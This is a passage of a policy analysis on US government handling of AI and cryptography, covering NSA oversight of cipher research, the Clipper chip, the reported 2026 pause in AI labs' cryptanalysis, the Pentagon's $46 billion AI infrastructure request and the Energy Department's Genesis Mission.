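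This behaviour fits James Q. Wilson's view that agencies want few rivals, but it also fits a sincere fear of disclosure. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, argued publicly that open research could teach foreign governments to protect their messages and expose weaknesses in American ciphers. The case of DES shows that such exposure was possible, since the NSA knew of an attack that threatened ciphers in use.

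Inman's campaign led to a compromise in 1981, when a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not demand them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary review would harm research. Many authors took part and the NSA seldom objected, but the arrangement worked only while everyone with a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. A reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

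### The Clipper chip

Congress tried to settle which agency was in charge of protecting the government's unclassified computers with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The law gave the job to the Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and told it to draw on the NSA's advice. NIST had far fewer cryptographers and much less money than the NSA, so the NSA kept most of its influence.

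In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Its 80-bit key made it much stronger than DES. But the government would hold a copy of each chip's own key, split between two agencies, so that police with legal authority could listen in. With every call, the chip sent a field containing the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's own key. A receiving chip would not work without a valid field.

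Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the test for a valid field used a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random fields until one passed, which would take 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts on average. In Blaze's tests this took about 42 minutes and left the police with a useless field. The government bought thousands of Clipper telephones to start a market, but few private customers followed. Buyers at home and abroad could choose products to which the American government had no key.

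NIST chose the successor to DES through an open international competition. The winner, designed by Belgian academics, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and two years later the NSA approved it for top secret material. The agency still tried to shape standards, however. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random number generator after Snowden's documents strengthened suspicions that the NSA had built a back door into it.

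### The request of 2026

By 2026 AI companies were finding weaknesses in cryptography themselves. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of AES. Neither attack threatened a system in use, and Anthropic published both.

The companies' later discoveries were more sensitive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

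On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Google paused too, and Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to a Reuters story in Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied. All of these accounts depend on unnamed sources, and on 8 December the NSA pushed back, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

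Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are ciphers and signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

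The companies also cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and cooperation with security agencies, but opposes slowing the research itself. People come to trust a cipher after attempts to break it have failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

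The NSA has a reasonable case for caution. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) warned operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and some devices have cryptography built into hardware that their owners may have to replace. If a company published an attack now, those devices could stay exposed for years. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the companies' work. That would be a reason to pause the research as well as its publication, because there would then be no result to steal.

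How much time a pause would gain depends on how soon others could make the same discovery. Differential cryptanalysis reached the open literature about sixteen years after IBM found it, but public-key cryptography took only about six years after GCHQ's first work on it. The interval is probably shorter now. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

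According to the same report, the NSA was considering stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a first look at significant findings. It was unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The companies pay for this research themselves, so the NSA has no grant to take over, as it tried to with Adleman's. Clearances would let the government decide who may do the work, and some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results.

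A first look would also give the NSA an advantage over the rest of the government. Because the agency also breaks foreign codes, it could have reasons to keep a weakness secret while the State Department and the Treasury still relied on the same cipher. Since at least 2010 the White House has had a procedure in which departments argue over whether to disclose software flaws or exploit them, and the NSA runs its secretariat.

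## The Pentagon's request for 46 billion dollars of AI infrastructure

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion to build its own AI computing infrastructure, in its budget request for the fiscal year that began that October. By early December Congress had provided none of it. The Pentagon was still renting frontier models from companies, and a dispute with one of them had forced it to change suppliers on its classified networks.

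### What the money would buy

The Pentagon calls the programme Sovereign AI Infrastructure and describes it in one paragraph of the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The Pentagon had been buying graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, in scattered clusters, an approach it called inefficient and unaffordable. The new money would pay for a shared computing core, larger regional centres at home and abroad, and equipment in containers that units could take into the field. The regional centres would support a "strategic training core", which the Pentagon did not define. The term could mean a site for adapting companies' models or for training new ones.

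The $46 billion has three parts.

| Amount | Type of money | Who would spend it |
|---|---|---|
| $29.5 billion | Procurement | Office of the Secretary |
| $12.3 billion | Operations and maintenance | Defense Information Systems Agency |
| $4.2 billion | Procurement | Defense Information Systems Agency |

News reports gave different totals because they covered different parts of the request. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covers the $29.5 billion part. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* covers the smallest part, $4.2 billion, which had received no money in 2025 or 2026. Defence Blog adds that the procurement document names no agency to spend this money, but the overview lists it under the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks.

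The Pentagon calls the largest part of the request the AI Arsenal. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), it would pay for several hardened data centres, all approved for the most sensitive intelligence, and for their first GPUs and supercomputers. There is a practical reason to harden them: drones hit three Amazon facilities early in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *data centers* page, in what was probably the first confirmed combat strike on an American company's large data centres.

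None of the $46 billion is research money. The Pentagon requested research money for two smaller AI items: $2.4 billion for a largely classified programme called AI-Enabled Deterrence and $500 million for demonstration projects. Developing a frontier model would also require researchers and years of experiments, so the infrastructure request looks like a plan to host and adapt models rather than to compete with the companies that make them. "Sovereign" is also too strong a word for the plan, because contractors would own and operate some of the computing it funds.

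The Pentagon presented the programme as an investment for several agencies. One of its officials told DefenseScoop that the new centres would support AI across the whole federal government. Civilian agencies that do secret work could then get computing that they can't afford alone, much as Mahmood proposed. But they would depend on a defence organisation for it, and whoever runs a shared centre can decide whose work comes first when capacity is short. The request fits Niskanen's theory fairly well, since it was a single large package with very little detail about costs. Wilson's account suggests a smaller request, for computing that the Pentagon would keep for itself.

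### Why the request depended on one bill

The Pentagon asked for $1.1 trillion in regular discretionary money and another $350 billion in mandatory money, which Congress would have to provide through a reconciliation bill. The mandatory request included all $46 billion for AI infrastructure, most of the money for drones, and much of the money for new missiles.

This route appealed to the administration for several reasons. Republicans would not have to bargain with the minority party, which can otherwise demand more domestic spending in return for a larger defence budget. The money can be spent over several years, and *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the AI money as a multi-year investment. The Pentagon also didn't have to cut anything in its regular budget to make room, and the method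 had already worked in July 2025.

The main disadvantage was that the funding depended on a bill that might never pass. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* warned that requesting money outside the regular process greatly increased the risk of getting little or none. DISA had asked for $6.2 billion in regular money and $16.4 billion in mandatory money, nearly all of it for AI, so its budget could either more than triple or stay roughly the same.

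Senate appropriators, who write the yearly spending bills, disliked the method for other reasons. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they argued that one-time money gives companies no reason to invest in new capacity. They also pointed out that stopgap laws extend regular programmes but not those funded through reconciliation. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 bill, the Pentagon had committed only half the money in it.

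The appropriators had a stake in this argument, since other committees would control the reconciliation money. Their comparison is also a little unfair, because regular appropriations include salaries and fuel, which any department can spend quickly. Even so, using half the money in nearly a year is slow for a programme that would buy chips, which lose value every month.

### What Congress did

The plan was in trouble by June. House appropriators released the first draft of the regular defence spending bill (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). In the same week, Senate appropriators doubted that another defence reconciliation bill could pass, and the president's plans for ships, munitions and missile defence relied heavily on one (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). Later that month, the House added a requirement for scrutiny of proposed data centres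 on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

In July House Republicans proposed a much smaller reconciliation package, with $60 billion for defence (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The $46 billion for AI infrastructure would have taken more than three-quarters of that. The House adopted the budget resolution, the first step towards such a bill, by two votes. Some Senate Republicans thought the defence sum too small (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*). The Senate did not vote before the November elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress from January.

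President Trump then urged Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before the new Congress met. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported that Hegseth called that sum the minimum, although some Pentagon officials were reportedly already working with committees on a smaller budget. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said it was an "open question" whether the party had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass massive defense bill*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen" and that any smaller one would have to cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation package*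 (2026).

In November the Senate's appropriators saved part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their draft of the regular bill. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists where most of the money would go: $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme, $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters and $3 billion for drones. These items total almost $59 billion, so even if the rest all went to AI infrastructure, the programme would get less than a third of the $46 billion the Pentagon wanted.

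Like the AI infrastructure, Golden Dome was new and depended on reconciliation. The Senate draft gave it a little over half of the requested $17 billion. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports the draft's warning that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme. Golden Dome had an executive order behind it, and its contractors were already at work. Munitions and fighters have existing factories, and the Iran war had used up missiles that the services urgently needed to replace. The AI infrastructure had no earlier budget and no finished site that a member of Congress could defend.

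### The size of the request

The Energy Department asked for $1.2 billion for its own AI programme, the Genesis Mission, in the same budget. The Pentagon's request was about 38 times as large, a ratio that has attracted attention as a measure of how far the government favours defence. The ratio compares only what the two departments requested, and Congress may fund them in different proportions. It also leaves out the supercomputers that the Energy Department already owns.

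The Pentagon's $46 billion request is large but not overwhelming compared with what companies spend. It would pay for about 94 training runs at the estimated cost of Grok 4, or about 15 at the $3 billion that a comparable run might cost by the end of 2026. But Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate $46 billion would cover little more than a year of its computing. The Pentagon would also get fewer chips for its money than a company would, because it wanted several hardened buildings cleared for secret work, which cost more than ordinary ones.

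The Army has found a way to get data centres built without appropriations. In March 2026 it chose companies to build commercial data centres on leased military land at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies pay for construction and would own the machines. If Congress refuses the $46 billion, this arrangement may be the more likely source of computing on military bases, but it would leave the Pentagon as a landlord and customer, which is close to its present position.

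### The Iran war and software money

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, pushed up the Pentagon's AI spending. On 5 June the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which told every national security agency to speed up its use of AI. Its four aims were adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. A presidential memorandum cannot provide the money to carry out its orders.

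Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, argued that the money for AI software was running out just as the order arrived. Military commands buy most of this software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for fuel, exercises and repairs. By May the Pentagon's comptroller had put the cost of the war at $29 billion, an incomplete figure, and the head of the Navy said that training and flight hours were already being cut. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defence. The closest item to AI software was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

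Lackey discloses in the article that he works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, so he has an obvious reason to ask for a separate budget line for such software. The pressure on operating accounts is still real, and Rogers was still talking about a shortfall in the defence budget in November. It is less clear how much AI software the commands gave up because of it. The 2027 budget request also included more than $1.5 billion for wider use of Palantir's Maven, a command and targeting system, so at least some such software had support (Pub K Group's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*).

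The $46 billion would not have solved Lackey's problem. Its $12.3 billion for operations was set aside for DISA, so a regional command could not have spent it on planning software. The Pentagon could have ended up with new data centres but commands that could not afford the programs to run in them. Meanwhile, the House's draft spending bill would let Hegseth cut $1 billion from across the department on the assumption that AI tools would save that much, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary*.

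### Renting frontier models

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. Together they allowed it to spend at most $800 million, less than two percent of the $46 billion it later requested for AI infrastructure. The contracts let it start using frontier models years before it could have built its own.

Most Pentagon staff access AI models through GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By the start of July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, more than half of the roughly three million people it was meant for (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late August the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

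The number of people using GenAI.mil is a poor measure of how much it helps them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, spoke to officials who use it. One required staff to run every product through AI before bringing it in. Another, who pays privately for Anthropic's Claude, said they can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. This official could not connect GenAI.mil to email or other programs, or use it to build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Access seems to vary, since GenAI.mil staff were teaching sailors to build agents in July. These are two anonymous accounts, but the second suggests that a department can have a frontier model and still use it far less effectively than a private subscriber does.

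### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's models were the first frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, insisting on the right to use the models for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and began to remove its models.

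Anthropic went to court, and the case split in two because the Pentagon had used two different laws. A federal court in California ruled on one designation, and the other was before an appeals court in Washington, which had not suspended it by September. That month, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow within weeks. The NSA continued to use Anthropic's models.

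Michael told reporters that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He had ordered the change and had every reason to call it a success. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports of difficulty they cite date from March, when the move had barely begun. By the autumn the Pentagon had probably replaced Anthropic in most of its systems, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether the new models did the work as well.

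Running the model in a government-owned data centre would not have resolved the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was about the terms of use. A company can attach the same terms to a model wherever it runs. Government ownership would only have prevented the company from switching the model off from outside or quietly replacing it with another version. To escape the company's terms, the Pentagon would have to train its own model, use an open one, or find a supplier willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. It chose the last option, which required no new data centres.

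Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely on a single model, because any supplier might fall behind. Buying from several companies protects against this and costs little compared with $46 billion, though it works only while at least one leading company accepts the Pentagon's terms. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild more of its own capacity, above all its control over military data and the expertise to judge what it buys. More GPUs would do little to fix one problem they point out, which is that Palantir owns Maven even though taxpayers paid for its development.

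The timing suggests that the dispute did not create the request. The dispute became public only about two months before the budget came out, when planning would normally have been well advanced. The Pentagon mainly justified the programme by arguing that buying chips in small lots is wasteful. The dispute made the word "sovereign" more appealing, but it did not win the votes in Congress.

### The Super Intelligence Office

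The office in charge of AI across the Pentagon, which runs GenAI.mil and manages the Maven programme, was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until autumn 2026. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. The new name doesn't mean the office has a more capable kind of AI. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes and partnerships would continue without interruption.

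The office has since told the public less about itself. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found in November that the office's website named only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, though earlier versions had listed other officials. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, appointed to direct Maven only that summer, no longer held the post, and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running Maven.

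Some of this may be ordinary confusion during a reorganisation. But Maven had become one of the military's main systems for running operations, and Congress and the companies that supply it need to know who is responsible. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that this "isn't a minor detail".

Authority over the proposed infrastructure would have been divided as well. In January 2026 Hegseth made Michael the Pentagon's single chief technology officer, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and the budget lists the AI Arsenal under Michael's office. DISA would have spent the other $16.5 billion, and the Super Intelligence Office would have run the main systems that used the computers. Michael's office also oversees the Super Intelligence Office, which might help with coordination, but a member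 of Congress asking why a data centre was late might still have had to question all three bodies.

### Whether money becomes capability

Large budgets do not reliably produce AI capability, and the Pentagon's has not put it far ahead of every other department. In 2025, no part of the Pentagon was known to have more computing power for classified work than Central Command, which had 28 chips.

The Pentagon's history with large computing projects is discouraging. In October 2019 it awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $10 billion for a single cloud system, a network of rented computers that the whole department would share. Amazon, the losing bidder, sued. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 and signed new ones with four companies in December 2022, more than three years after the original award. A plan to buy GPUs for several new data centres at once could attract similar lawsuits,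 and a three-year delay would last about as long as some AI servers stay economical.

More recent evidence suggests that the difficulty goes beyond one contract. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), a review of the House and Senate versions of the yearly defence policy bill, found lawmakers worried that the Pentagon had not used the flexible buying powers they had already given it. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, studied how federal agencies buy AI. Officials reported trouble finding experts, writing requirements, testing systems early and predicting prices, and the auditors urged agencies to collect and apply the lessons of past purchases. An agency with more money would still have most of these problems.

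In November the Pentagon also failed its ninth audit. A failed audit means that a department can't fully account for what it owns, not that it spends badly. But it does suggest that the Pentagon might struggle to keep track of tens of billions of dollars of new equipment.

The Pentagon can move quickly when it buys access to existing AI. GenAI.mil gained its 1.7 million users in about seven months, and Michael's office moved most classified work to new suppliers in about the same time. In both cases, companies had already trained the models, and the Pentagon had to connect, approve and pay for them. To spend the $46 billion, it would have had to choose sites, find electricity, build secure halls and install equipment before anyone could use the infrastructure.

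The Pentagon would then have had to keep the equipment up to date. The budget line that contains the AI Arsenal had $474 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in 2026, including money from reconciliation. The request would have raised it to $30.7 billion in 2027. For the four years after that, the Pentagon planned a total of about $1.2 billion in regular funding for everything on the line, enough to replace only a small fraction of the first chips when they became obsolete.

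## The Energy Department's Genesis Mission

The Pentagon asked Congress for money to build large AI computers, but the Energy Department already had some. In November 2025 the department ran the three fastest machines on the Top500 list: El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. That same month President Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. If any civilian US agency builds its own advanced AI, it will probably be the Energy Department.

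### The order and the platform

Trump signed the executive order on 24 November 2025, directing the department to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the computers, data and experimental equipment of its 17 national laboratories. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The larger aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, runs the programme.

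The platform is meant to let AI do much of the routine work of research. A model trained on earlier results might propose a new alloy, which a supercomputer would simulate and a robotic laboratory would make and test. The measurements would go back into the training data, and the model would propose another alloy. Much of the difficulty is in the data. The laboratories have collected it over decades, and it often needs cleaning before a model can learn from it. Gil called data "the heart of the equation" in December 2025, and almost a year later he said this work still needed a huge effort.

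*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the first large awards paid for two shared parts of the platform. Argonne received $30 million to lead the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which aims to build "self-improving" models for science and engineering. Four laboratories received $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will store models and data and distribute them to researchers elsewhere.

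### The new machines

In October 2025, a month before the order, the department announced a new way of paying for supercomputers. Companies supply the machines and much of the capital, a laboratory supplies the site and power, and both sides share the computing time.

Argonne's partners, Nvidia and Oracle, planned a machine called Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and another called Solstice with 100,000. AMD agreed to supply the chips for two machines at Oak Ridge. Lux, which also involves Oracle, was due in 2026, and Discovery is due for delivery in 2028. Los Alamos ordered two machines with Nvidia chips, Vision for open science and Mission for classified weapons work.

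Solstice would be large enough to matter for frontier AI. A Blackwell chip does a little more than twice as much training work as an H100, so all of Solstice could repeat Grok 4's training in six or seven weeks. Equinox would take about fifteen months. But a frontier training run at the end of 2026 probably costs about six times as much as Grok 4's did, so it would likely take at least nine months on Solstice, and longer if Nvidia and Oracle are using part of the machine.

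The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, published in spring 2026, requests $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The office would oversee the Genesis Mission and spend much of its money on buying and operating AI supercomputers at the laboratories.

### Where the money came from

The executive order provided no money. Officials have since announced several large sums for the mission, but they overlap.

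| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $150 million | Preparing scientific data and developing AI models for science | New money in the reconciliation law |
| July 2025 | $115 million | AI for the nuclear weapons agency | New money in the reconciliation law |
| December 2025 | $320 million | Awards, largely to national laboratories | Regular budgets and the July 2025 law |
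| March 2026 | $293 million | A call for research proposals | Mostly regular budgets |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | Request for the new AI and quantum office | Proposed transfer from the Office of Science |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies | No published breakdown |

The money that is most clearly new is the $265 million in the July 2025 law, which Congress passed four months before the mission existed. Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, credited that law with "helping to kickstart Genesis". Some of the $265 million went into the $320 million of awards that December, so adding the two sums would count some money twice. Zhang notes that the department had opened some of the competitions for those awards in 2024, under the previous president.

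*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the science policy think tank IFP, traces most of the December and March money to the department's regular budget or to laboratory directors' discretionary funds. The March call attracted far more proposals than the department could fund. By October, the department had chosen 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). An equal split of the $293 million would give each project about $1 million.

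The largest figure, more than $5 billion, is the hardest to interpret. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. It doesn't specify how much each agency will give, over how many years, or whether existing datasets count towards the total. Congress had created no separate fund for the mission, so agencies would have to use money they already had or expected to get. Most of the $5 billion is therefore probably existing research money that has been relabelled, though the exact share is unknown.

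Companies have promised a further $2.5 billion in forms such as computing time and access to models. These could be very useful to a laboratory, but it can't use them to pay salaries or electricity bills. A company may also value its contribution at the price it charges customers, which can be well above the cost of providing the service.

### What Congress decided

The proposed AI and quantum office would have taken nearly all its money from existing science. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says the administration reallocated the $1.2 billion from the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of research in the physical sciences. That office's budget would have fallen 13 percent, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. The total budget for all the offices under Gil would have risen by only $116 million.

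The spending bill the House drafted in May included no money for the new office. It instead raised funding for the Office of Science to about $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the administration wanted. The House Appropriations Committee still supported the Genesis Mission and increased funding for AI and supercomputing, but within the existing Office of Science. It also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

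The committee had some reason to ask, because the department's case for $1.2 billion is only a few pages long and gives no price for any single computer. Its breakdown by location assigns the entire sum to headquarters in Washington, although the machines would be in Illinois and Tennessee. A member of Congress from either state would find it easier to defend money assigned to a named laboratory.

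The Senate rejected the office too. Its draft bill, released on 12 November, would let three existing offices spend up to about $467.8 million on Genesis work, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). That is less than 40 percent of the sum requested for the new office alone. Neither bill had become law by early December. The department was operating under a stopgap law that holds funding at 2026 levels until 11 December, and the AI and quantum office had no appropriation in 2026.

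Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its full scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. Niskanen's theory predicts Gil's campaign for a larger budget. Wilson's account better explains the request for a separate office, because that office would have controlled its own money without competing against physics or biology each year, a competition that Congress kept in place.

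### Did AI take money from physics?

Scientists began to worry before the budget request came out. When the department created separate offices for AI and fusion in late 2025, the science journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the Office of Science could shrink to whatever research was left over. One long-time observer told Cho, "We can't abandon the rest of science". In spring 2026 the department reorganised its particle physics and nuclear physics programmes, and physicists expected it to cut funding for both to help pay for Genesis. Nadia Fomin, a nuclear physicist at the University of Tennessee, said the whole community was "very worried".

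The budget request justified much of this concern. It proposed cutting advanced computing by only 1 percent, but each of the two physics programmes by about 9 percent. Basic energy sciences, which pays for chemistry, materials research and large X-ray sources, would have lost 20 percent, and biological and environmental research more than half its budget. The American Institute of Physics reports that environmental modelling would have fallen by 76 percent, with much of the remaining work directed towards AI and Genesis.

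The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives AI spending for each programme. Of the $189 million that the two physics programmes would have lost together, little more than $1 million would have come from AI and the rest from other physics.

Non-AI research fared better in the funding Congress had already approved for 2026. Particle physics received about $11 million more than in 2025 while its AI spending grew by $15 million, so the rest of the programme lost about $4.5 million, or 0.4 percent. Nuclear physics spent $14 million more on AI, but its total budget grew by $40 million, so its other work gained as well. These figures depend on how officials label projects. Using AI to pick out rare collisions in detector data is still physics, but a programme manager has an obvious reason to call it AI when the president has made AI a priority.

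Gil disputed reports that the under secretary's office was diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The yearly totals cannot settle the dispute, because they don't show whether officials moved money between projects after Congress approved it. The proposed 2027 transfer is much better documented, and both chambers refused it.

Some physicists have tried to benefit from the mission. In a March 2026 presentation, the Department of Energy's physics office (2026) told advisers that particle physicists' expertise "plays a key role" in Genesis. Deborah Ross, a Democrat on the House Science Committee, supported the mission but said in December 2025 that the administration had undermined it by cancelling billions of dollars in grants and dismissing leading scientists.

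### What the laboratories are training

Most of the models the laboratories train are scientific models, which learn from measurements or simulations and answer a narrow kind of question. A common type is the surrogate model. To make one, researchers run a slow simulation thousands of times with different starting conditions, then train a neural network to predict the results. The network can estimate the outcome of a new case in seconds, while the simulation might take days. Its estimates become unreliable when a case is very different from those it learned from, so researchers still check important results with the full simulation.

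A scientific model can be large without being a frontier model. In 2024, researchers at Oak Ridge used the Frontier supercomputer to scale a climate model called ORBIT to 113 billion weights, more than Switzerland's Apertus has. ORBIT predicts variables such as temperature and wind, but it can't summarise a diplomatic cable or write software.

The laboratories get general-purpose AI from companies. In December 2025 the department signed memorandums of understanding, which generally commit neither side to spend money, with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Google DeepMind gave scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to its AI co-scientist, a system that reads research papers and proposes hypotheses. The laboratories can connect such systems to their own data and simulation programs, or adapt them if the company allows it.

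The models consortium comes closest to trying to build something more general. Its $30 million, which has to cover researchers as well as computing, is about 6 percent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. "Self-improving" here means that the models learn from the results of the experiments they propose, a much narrower ambition than AI that designs its own successor.

The word "frontier" in the department's budget papers can also mislead. One programme is developing what it calls a "Frontier-AI prototype" to help companies search records from the Fast Flux Test Facility, an experimental reactor that closed decades ago. The prototype could save reactor designers time, but building it has little to do with training a frontier model.

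The department could still attempt one. The laboratories have people who know how to keep thousands of processors working on a single problem for weeks. Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories, so their employees aren't subject to the federal pay scale, although AI companies still pay far more. If Solstice is finished as planned, a lack of computing power would no longer rule out training a model like Grok 4, though such a model would remain well behind the newest ones. The department would still have to give a large part of the machine to one project for months, while hundreds of research teams waited to use it. Nothing in its published budget suggests that it intends to do this.

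### How civilian is the department?

The Energy Department is by law a civilian agency, but most of its budget now serves military purposes. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after nuclear weapons, works to prevent their spread, and develops reactors for warships. The NNSA would receive $32.8 billion, or 61 percent, of the $53.9 billion requested for the department for 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) puts the proposed increase for the NNSA at 29 percent.

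The weapons agency has a smaller share of the AI money: $283 million of the $889 million the department reports spending on AI in 2026, or nearly a third. The proposed AI and quantum office would have reduced that share to 11 percent by adding $1.2 billion on the civilian side. Congress refused to fund the office, which protected physics and biology from a large cut but left weapons work with a larger share of the department's AI budget than the administration had planned.

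The mission mixes the two kinds of work. Of the 18 scientific challenges that the White House described in July 2026, three belong wholly or partly to the NNSA. One would use AI agents to speed up the design and testing of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons, in partnership with the Pentagon. In turn, two of the weapons laboratories lead 13 Genesis projects on subjects that include fusion energy and critical minerals, Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*.

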